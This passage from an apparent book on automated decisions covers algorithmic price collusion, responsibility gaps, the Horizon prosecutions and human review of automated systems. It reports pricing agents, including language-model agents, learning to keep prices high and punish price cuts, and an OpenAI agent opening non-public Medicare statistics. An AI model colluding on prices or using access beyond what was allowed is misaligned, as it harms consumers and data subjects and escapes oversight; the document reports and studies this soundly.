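Both of these failures were obvious within the hour. Competing firms' pricing programs could also settle on high prices and stay there, which would be harder to notice. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of the sellers had already automated their pricing by 2015.

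Older pricing software follows rules that somebody wrote, as in the textbook example. Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, a method in which a program works out by trial and error what each price is worth. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, here the prices that both firms charged last time, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit that follows from choosing that price in that situation, including later profits, which count for somewhat less than immediate ones. After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

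Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q_old(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q_old(s′, a′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price chosen, π the profit just earned and *s′* the new situation. The last term is the highest value in the row for *s′*. The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts, and δ sets how much future profit counts relative to present profit.

For example, a cell might have a value of 100, with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95. The program charges the cell's price and earns 6, and the best cell in the new row has a value of 110. The first cell's new value is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (6 + 0.95 × 110), or about 101.6. The price turned out slightly better than expected, so its value rises and the program becomes slightly more likely to choose it again.

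The program starts by setting prices at random, because if it always chose the price that looked best, it would never try the others. It then relies more and more on its table. Nothing in the formula refers to a competitor's interests or to an agreement.

### What happened when two programs competed

Calvano and colleagues put two such programs in a simulated market with similar products and equal costs. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period, so it faced 225 possible situations and kept a table of 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of demand. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session ended once both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

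They compared the results with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm can raise its profit in a single period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is the one that gives the two firms the highest joint profit. Their index measures how far the firms have moved from the first towards the second:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

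If firms would earn 20 each under competition and 30 each under monopoly, and they actually earn 28, the index is (28 − 20)/(30 − 20) = 0.8. The index is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It measures profits, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that prices are four-fifths of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, because a small change in price near the monopoly level has little effect on profit.

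Across the settings tested, the average index ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. But high prices alone do not prove collusion. Two badly trained programs might overcharge by mistake, and each could then earn more by undercutting the other. Economists use "collusion" only when firms keep prices high because a price cut would bring retaliation.

To test for this, the researchers waited until the prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price in the next period by about 13 per cent, to around 1.54. Both usually returned to their original prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

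Retaliation can deter a price cut only if the programs store past prices and give weight to future profit, so the researchers also tested both conditions. When they removed the memory, profits fell close to the competitive level. When they lowered δ, the weight on future profit, from 0.95 to 0.35, the index dropped from more than 0.8 to 0.16, not far above the 0.12 that could arise because the permitted prices did not include the exact competitive one. These drops would not be expected if the programs had merely failed to learn.

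Adding competitors weakened collusion but did not end it. The index fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. With two firms, the index was still 0.71 when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's.

### From simulated markets to real ones

The most practical objection is that these programs learn slowly. At the midpoint of the settings, a session took 850,000 periods on average to settle. That would take about 97 years for a shop that repriced every hour, and a little over a year and a half for one that repriced every minute, which would often charge random prices during that time. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale remains an open issue, but add that prices start to rise well before a session settles. A firm might also train its program in a simulation first, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulated rival resembled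 the real one.

The results also depended on other parts of the design. Both firms used the same learning method with the same settings, could see each other's past prices perfectly and faced a stable market. Large random changes in demand lowered the index to 0.70, which is still high. But real markets combine several of these complications, and firms may buy software that works quite differently.

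Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the concern extends beyond simulations. Stephanie Assad and her co-authors studied the period after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose after apparent adoption only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. If the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, one would expect stations without rivals to benefit too. The pattern fits weaker competition, but the researchers had to infer adoption and could not force a price cut to see how the other station's program would respond.

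Language models weaken the objection about speed because they are already trained on a great deal of text. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024, last revised September 2025) reports that pricing agents built on such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A manager who asks for steady long-term profit may therefore unintentionally influence how her agent treats competitors. The simulations do not establish how often firms use such agents or what happens when customers and rivals behave less predictably.

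### RealPage and shared data

Programs can also align prices without learning by trial and error if they share a supplier. The US company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that landlords who should have been competing gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, and that the software used it to recommend rents to all of them. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the government alleged that the software made accepting easier than refusing.

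In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement that would bar RealPage from using competing landlords' confidential data when recommending rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old. It would also have to change features that limited rent reductions and accept a court-appointed monitor. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

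The case was easier to bring than one over programs like those in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would have been, because it involved a company to sue, customers who had signed contracts with it, and a flow of data that a court could restrict. If two independent programs learned to match each other's prices from public information alone, a court would have no exchange of data to forbid. It might also find no agreement, which courts have traditionally looked for in competition cases.

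### Who can still govern such a market

No one could approve each E-mini trade, but people at the exchange had decided in advance when trading should stop, and their rule worked within seconds. Regulators could then obtain records of every trade, and they published a detailed account less than five months later. People can still govern a market without deciding individual trades if they can halt it, reconstruct what happened and change the conditions under which the programs trade.

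Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate how much the fast traders' behaviour cost slower market makers, but could not, because the futures regulator closed academic access to the data after they had published their first results. The regulator still had the records, but outside researchers could no longer use them to test its conclusions.

More capable trading programs may also make past crashes a poorer guide to future ones. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the UK financial system, warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and sell at the same time. It also said a model might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. The committee had not observed either of these happening. A trading pause could interrupt a sudden wave of selling, but it would not reveal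 whether a program had helped cause it.

Pauses are even less useful against high prices, because shoppers can be overcharged by 8 per cent without a crash to signal the problem. An authority that looks only at prices may not be able to tell collusion from rising costs. However, pricing software can be easier to examine than a human cartel. Calvano and colleagues could test how their programs would respond to any price, including prices that never occurred in the market, which an investigator cannot do with human sales managers. A competition authority could run the same test on real pricing programs if it had the power to obtain them, but firms typically do not disclose details of their software.

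## Why no one may be answerable for an automated decision

After the flash crash, each firm could explain its own program, but none could explain the collapse. An institution may have no one to answer for a decision even when no outside program is involved. Many people may each contribute a little to the result, or no one may be able to foresee what a learning system will do. The institution may also blame an operator who had little control, or keep complainants away from anyone with authority.

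### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for a government policy because so many officials contribute to it. He called this the "problem of many hands." The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors carried over from an earlier model, where hardware safety locks had masked them. Engineers left those locks out of the new machine because they trusted the software. The manufacturer assured hospitals that overdoses could not happen, and operators got used to clearing frequent, cryptic error messages.

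Information and authority, two of the five conditions for accountable oversight, are missing here. Each person knew about one step and could change only that step. Thompson thought a forum should still judge each official by what she contributed and what she knew or should have known, and that her responsibility does not shrink because others contributed too. That helps a forum judge a past harm, but to prevent the next one, the institution also has to give somebody authority over the whole process.

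When an institution buys software from a vendor, people it cannot supervise help shape its decisions. Prosecutors in England and Wales must give the defence any material that may help it. *Disclosure's Black Box*, published on Mondaq, considers a fraud case in which an AI system sorts five million documents. The system might miss a dull e-mail that matters only in context. The prosecutor chose the system and wrote its instructions, but the vendor chose the training data and the ranking method, and may keep both secret.

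### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame, such as knowledge and control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. He argued that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine answers for its design, and the operator for using it as instructed. But a learning system changes its own rules while it runs, so the manufacturer cannot know what it will do and the operator cannot control it. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues tested are an example, because the researchers wrote the learning formula but not the retaliation that emerged from it. In such cases, the people in charge could not have known how the system would behave, however competent they were.

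Critics reply that somebody chose to use the system. The philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices and practices, and that complexity alone does not create one. A dog owner cannot predict which visitor her dog will bite, but she decided to keep the dog and leave the gate open. Likewise, a bank that retrains its credit model every night knows that some refusals will be wrong, though not which ones. Its managers chose how often to retrain it, how much error to accept and whether to check the results, so they can answer for taking the risk.

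The reply is convincing for most institutional uses, but it leaves some gaps in responsibility. If a firm tests and monitors a system thoroughly, and the system still harms someone in a way no competent engineer would have expected, blaming the manager means blaming her for bad luck. Similarly, a careful driver isn't to blame when well-maintained brakes fail. More often, a board, a purchasing department and a vendor share the decision to use the system, which brings back the problem of many hands. Even a manager who accepts responsibility for that decision may be unable to tell a customer why the model refused her.

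### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when the operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while the car drove itself. Federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors decided against charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some of the blame, because she had been streaming a television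 show. But her job was to watch a machine that seldom fails, which people do badly, and no criminal trial examined Uber's decisions about the brakes.

In these cases someone has to answer to a forum, but that person lacked the time or authority to prevent the harm. Australia's health department used a milder version of the same defence when it blamed assessors for mistaken aged care results.

### Accountability sinks

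An accountability sink is an arrangement that separates people affected by a decision from anyone able to change it. The economist Dan Davies coined the term in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which draws on the management theorist Stafford Beer. One of Davies's examples involves no software. In 1999, 440 squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's airport without the right papers, and staff of the airline KLM put them into a shredder, following an instruction from the agriculture ministry. The officials who made the rule never had to deal with the animals.

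In an accountability sink, someone may have the information and authority to change a decision, but complaints reach only employees who cannot change it. Software makes this easier to arrange, because a call centre can read out a program's decision without employing anyone who understands it. Denying front-line staff this authority can be useful, since a clerk who cannot change a benefit payment cannot be bribed or bullied into changing it. But it does harm when people have no other way to reach someone who can change the decision.

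A senior official's signature does not guarantee that anyone is answerable for an automated decision. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that officials may keep the right to sign while software settles most of the decision by retrieving and ranking records and drafting the recommendation. Niu compares this with Tang China, where palace eunuchs who began as messengers gained power by choosing which reports reached the emperor first. The paper also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digitised. Niu argues that such administrations deal with failures internally before the public hears of them. But they may also have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents cannot show which explanation is correct.

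### Blame, liability and the duty to explain

"Who is responsible?" can mean who is morally to blame, who is legally liable or who has to explain what happened. Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly, and it usually requires knowledge and control. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty, and the law can impose it without fault, as when an employer has to pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness. The duty to explain comes with a position, so a new minister has to explain her predecessor's failed computer system to parliament even if she opposed it.

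In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. It did not need to find out which employee was at fault or why the chatbot gave that answer.

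Even when no one can be blamed for an automated decision, a court can still order compensation or a parliament can demand an explanation. But compensation can also take the place of an explanation. A bank that quietly settles every complaint about its credit model may never have to examine the model.

### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office, a state-owned British company, introduced the Horizon accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to make up the difference if they held less cash than Horizon showed. If they could not, the Post Office often prosecuted them itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, while the Law Gazette gives more than 900 from 1999. The higher figure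 probably includes cases that other authorities prosecuted.

English courts had long presumed that mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights, worked properly. Parliament set a stricter rule for computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces. A party who relied on a computer record had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the record inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record.

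In 1995 the Post Office wrote to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, to support changing this rule, as Computer Weekly revealed in 2021. The Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and section 69 ceased to apply in 2000. The courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. According to the barrister Paul Marshall, whose argument the Solicitors Journal summarises, the Commission had assumed that most computer errors are either visible to the operator or caused by what the operator types. Horizon had some faults that operators could not see and that were not caused by what they typed.

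The change shifted the initial burden from the prosecution to the defence. Suppose Horizon showed that a branch should hold £24,000, but the safe contained £20,000. Under section 69, the Post Office would have had to show that Horizon was working before using the figure. From 2000, the court assumed that it was, and the Post Office had to prove this only if the sub-postmaster produced some evidence of a fault. The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it could use the disputed figure to do so.

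Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal* calls this hurdle usually insurmountable and cites the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress whom a jury convicted in 2010. Defendants could see their own screens but not Horizon's internal records. The Post Office knew of bugs that a sub-postmaster could not have noticed but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

It is less clear how many convictions the presumption itself caused. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) notes that nobody apparently invoked it expressly in the Horizon cases, though a presumption can shape a trial without anyone mentioning it. Section 69 might not have saved the defendants, because in *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that her shop's tills were working. The Post Office could have called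 an employee who knew equally little about Horizon's bugs. The Post Office's silence about those bugs therefore seems at least as important as the burden of proof.

The sub-postmasters were in a moral crumple zone, since they were closest to the software but had almost no control over it. In December 2019, in a civil case that hundreds of them had brought, Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. Courts began to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

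### Attempts to change the presumption

The presumption is still in force, although the convictions have been overturned. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the replies "in due course". It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounting figures, and to leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Excluding breathalyser readings is questionable, because a breathalyser also calculates its results.

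In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed reviving section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The government had objected to a similar idea in 2024, saying that almost every criminal case relies on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors (quoted in Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). In March Chakrabarti offered a version that largely meets this objection. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. In all other cases, the court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable.

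Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He also cited a letter from her describing stricter requirements for computer evidence in France, Germany and India. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment the same day, trusting the minister to continue. New criminal rules alone would not help people in civil cases, such as Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who went bankrupt after challenging the Post Office. They also might not resolve the question Baroness Kidron raised in the same debate of how a person can contest evidence from a system she has no proper access to.

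Restoring section 69 would also be a poor fit for some newer software. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both the old section and the presumption are outdated now that criminal justice bodies use systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching program can work as designed and still pick out the wrong man. According to the Law Gazette, nine experts told the government in 2020 that the presumption was unsafe, partly because it suggests that a computer is either working or not.

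The Post Office is opposing appeals by people convicted while using Capture, an accounting program that came before Horizon. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, defended opposing them in May 2026, saying it was unclear how far the convictions had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence against the defendants. The government's advisory board on Horizon compensation replied that the Post Office had a blatant conflict of interest, and that the independent commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice had already found a clear case that the convictions were unsafe.

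### Who answered for the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Unlike the Horizon defendants, the agency that runs Medicare did not know that anything had gone wrong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing its training incidents. The company told the government on 10 September, in an e-mail to a publicly available address, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September.

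For twelve weeks, no Australian forum could ask about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that it might never have come to light without the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

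Kwon gave these answers in Sydney on 6 October, to a parliamentary committee on AI. Sam Altman, who heads the company, declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said the response had not been good enough. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon could explain the delay for the company without being personally to blame for it. Nobody had yet settled the company's liability, and the government was still considering whether the agent's access had broken Australian law.

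OpenAI largely decided for itself when to start explaining the incident. In September, after press reports about a different incident, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI systems, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Australia is considering mandatory reports of such incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would support. OpenAI's reason for waiting was that it was still investigating, so a reporting duty would have to set a deadline that applies even during an investigation.

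### Companies with no human members

Parliament could summon OpenAI because people run it, but the US law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law may already permit a company that nobody runs. In his proposal, a person founds a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, or owner. She adopts an operating agreement, which sets the company's internal rules, requiring it to do whatever a particular program determines. She then gives the company some money and resigns, leaving it with no members. The program has no legal rights, but through the company it could in effect own property, sign contracts and go to court.

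Under a model statute that many states have used, an LLC must dissolve after 90 consecutive days without a member, but Bayern argues that the statute lets an operating agreement change this rule. He also suggests that two LLCs could own each other, so that each would always have a member. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would accept such readings of laws written for businesses with people behind them. An operating agreement is a contract, and it is unclear who could enforce or amend it once every member had left. Banks would be a practical obstacle, because they generally have to identify the people who control a company's account.

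Lynn LoPucki, another US law professor, warned against the possibility in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that such companies would appeal to criminals, and that states have little incentive to keep them out because they compete for company registrations. A court could seize the company's money if it found the money in time, but there would be no director to question or imprison. A court could hold the company liable in principle, but none of the five conditions could be met, because each requires a person.

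Several states have since legislated against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws do not clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, in which the legal person is the company and the program only directs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer because it would also bar AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers. To enforce such a ban, the state would have to check who actually runs its registered companies.

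## Why a human reviewer often fails to correct the machine

Most institutions that automate decisions employ people to review them. Suppose software at a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 3 per cent of them, or 300, wrong. If the office's 20 reviewers each work seven hours and look at every case, they have about 50 seconds per case. In that time a reviewer can read a summary and click "approve", but not ring an employer or compare payslips with a bank statement.

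If a real check takes ten minutes, the team can check 840 of the day's 10,000 cases. A random selection of 840 would contain about 25 of the 300 errors, so about 275 wrong decisions would go out unchecked even if the reviewers caught every error in the cases they checked. Giving all 10,000 cases a real check would take about 238 reviewers, who might well cost more than the software saves.

The office could do better by choosing which cases to check. If it could identify a group with three times the error rate, 840 checks there would cover about 76 errors. But this requires some sign that a case is doubtful, and wrong decisions often look ordinary. The plumber's file in the earlier loan example contained a stranger's default, but on the bank's screen she looked like any other applicant with a poor score.

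Review takes even longer when a program produces code or long documents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use AI agents to write software. The developers found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A test covers only the situations somebody thought of, so code can pass every test and still fail in use. The researchers chose developers with experience of agents, so less practised reviewers probably find the task even harder. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same technology company as the researchers.

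### Automation bias and anchoring

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look for errors. Automation bias can lead a caseworker to approve the software's refusal of a claim even though a letter in the file shows that the claimant qualifies. It can also lead her to miss a problem because the software raised no alert.

Some of this trust is reasonable. A reviewer at the benefits office who approves everything is right 97 per cent of the time, so careful reading would change very few of her decisions. Niu describes reduced vigilance as a rational response to a system that seldom fails. But the rare wrong case looks like all the others, especially when a language model has written it up fluently. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked right, and he would have had to look up each one to find out that they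 were false.

Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias somewhat, but he reports that the bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Explanations don't reliably help either, and in some of the experiments he reviews, people trusted wrong recommendations more when an explanation came with them.

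Even a reviewer who forms her own opinion may be subject to anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls later estimates towards it. Suppose a loan officer would put an applicant's risk of default at 5 per cent from the file alone. If he sees the software's estimate of 14 per cent first, he may settle on 10 and regard this as his own independent judgement. Scores can also change what people pay attention to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score.

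In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem behind these effects as one of the "ironies of automation". An institution installs a machine because it does a task better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. The staff also lose practice at the task because they now rarely do it themselves.

### The cost of disagreeing

A reviewer who notices an error still has to decide whether correcting it is worth the trouble. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a program that caseworkers in a Dutch city use when deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules based on the relevant statutes. The city stresses in its public register of algorithms that the caseworker makes the final decision.

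A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make that decision. De Troya and colleagues add that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in a written report, which quality assurance staff then check. The study's eight participants came from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society. None was a caseworker, and nobody in the study observed a caseworker giving way to the recommendation, so the point about written reports is an informed suspicion about how the office works.

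Requiring caseworkers to give written reasons only when they disagree with the system discourages them from correcting it. An office could reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the caseworker agreed.

The city also had no error figures that might have encouraged a caseworker to act on a doubt. Its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights said that errors happened but were so marginal "that no number can be attached to it". A caseworker who suspected a mistake could not tell whether others had found the same one.

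The risk of blame also discourages officials from overriding a system. Niu argues that an official who overrides the system and is wrong bears full responsibility, while one who follows it can point to its reliability. An official who follows the system may still end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for the system's error, if the case becomes a scandal, but most wrong decisions never become scandals.

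Niu compares the reviewer's position with that of the emperor in Ming China. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to make all executive decisions himself. Officials sent in far more reports and requests than one man could handle, so secretaries came to read them first and attach a slip with a proposed reply. Only the emperor could make a reply final, by writing in vermilion ink. He could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject it he had to work through the problem and write his own reply. The dynasty's official history records, in Niu's translation, that the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

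The comparison explains well why a polished draft tends to become the decision, but Niu goes too far in calling the two arrangements "structurally identical". The emperor could summon a secretary, ask for his reasons and dismiss him, while a caseworker has no such power over a program or the people who wrote it. The caseworker also answers to a manager, who may count how many cases she closes, while the emperor answered to nobody. A secretary's mistakes varied from slip to slip. A faulty software rule produces the same mistake in every similar case, which does more damage but also leaves a pattern that an auditor can find.

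### Green's two objections

Many laws and policies nevertheless rely on reviewers as the main safeguard. Of the 41 policy documents in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and the other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green's first objection to human oversight policies is that people cannot do what the policies ask. An institution can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Officials in courts and child welfare offices usually have discretion already, and Green argues that they tend to use it badly. None of the policies that require "meaningful" involvement sets a standard for recognising it. Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is really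 automated. This puts pressure on reviewers to override the software more often, which is an improvement only if they override the right cases.

The other objection is that requiring a reviewer makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and a court has no reason to consult a score that isn't allowed to change any.

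Austria's public employment service also praised the algorithm it used to sort job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion". Green concludes that if an agency doesn't trust a tool without a human check, it should improve the tool or stop using it. He also wants agencies to justify each tool publicly before adopting it.

The second objection is more robust because it would hold even if reviewers caught a fair share of errors. An agency could still point to the reviewers instead of measuring how often its software is wrong. The first objection depends on how well reviewers perform, and the evidence on that is more mixed than Green's summary suggests.

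### Experiments with reviewers

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova reported in 2024 that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. According to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, the people monitoring the system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Their choices of when to intervene were therefore worse than random.

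Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on real admissions decisions at a selective US university. They trained two models to predict which applicants the university would admit, one on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73 per cent of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. If the officers relied heavily on the scores, applicants should have done better when the officers saw the higher one.

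Which score the officers saw made little difference to admissions. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.0 per cent when officers saw the lower score and 4.4 per cent when they saw the higher one, a gap that chance could easily explain. The result rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but a modest influence remains possible, because one point would be about a quarter of these applicants' chance of admission.

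The admissions officers therefore did not simply follow the machine, but the experiment cannot show that they corrected it, because admissions decisions have no right answer to check a score against. The officers may also have given the scores little weight. They were experienced, had recommendation letters that the models lacked, and used the scores only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. Their position was very different from that of a benefits reviewer with 50 seconds and a button marked "approve".

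Face recognition does have right answers. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs selected with one of four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer saw three genuine matches and nine false ones, in which the algorithm had scored two different people as similar enough to be the same person. The false matches came from three security levels, and stricter levels require greater similarity for a match.

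Untrained volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches from the least strict level and 21 per cent of those from the strictest. They did worse at the strictest level because a strict algorithm has already rejected the easy cases and makes mistakes only with people who look very much alike. The rate at which volunteers accepted false matches also varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy.

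Strict settings make human review less effective, as Edakoth and colleagues warn, but they still let fewer errors through. In a million comparisons of different people, an algorithm with a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches. Reviewers who miss 8.5 per cent would pass 85 of them. At a stricter setting, with a rate of one in 100,000, the algorithm produces ten false matches, and reviewers who miss 21 per cent would pass about two.

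The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided, so the experiment measures how well people can see the errors but does not test for automation bias. An officer whose screen already displays "match" may do worse than the volunteers did.

### When overrides make results worse

The same volunteers rejected about a third of the genuine matches. The researchers had picked difficult pairs and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary use. But reviewers can turn right decisions into wrong ones too.

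Because most of the machine's decisions are right, reviewers who wrongly override even a small share of them can introduce as many errors as they fix. The 840 cases that the benefits office checks each day include about 25 errors and 815 correct decisions. If the reviewers fix 80 per cent of the errors, or 20, but wrongly change 5 per cent of the correct decisions, or about 41, the office ends the day with 21 more errors than it would have had without review. To break even, they could wrongly change no more than about 2.5 per cent of the correct decisions. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a wrongful refusal may leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a wrongful payment may cost the office very little.

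Bail decisions provide the best-known evidence that human judgement can perform worse than a formula. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a study by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors (2018), who trained a model on past cases and simulated the results of courts following it. The simulation suggested that courts could have cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more crime. The actual judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They were most likely to release a high-risk defendant when the current charge was minor.

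A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also outperformed them. This suggests that the judges' inconsistency was part of the problem, since a model that copies their general habits leaves out their day-to-day variation.

These simulations have to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. Kleinberg and his co-authors addressed this by using the courts' random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. Their study also compares a model with judges working alone, so it is only indirect evidence about overrides. A 2019 laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen provides more direct evidence. People who saw an algorithm's risk predictions forecast more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm, so on average they lost accuracy by departing from its advice.

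Overrides can also be unfair. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a Kentucky reform that set recommended bail decisions based on risk scores. Judges overrode the recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones.

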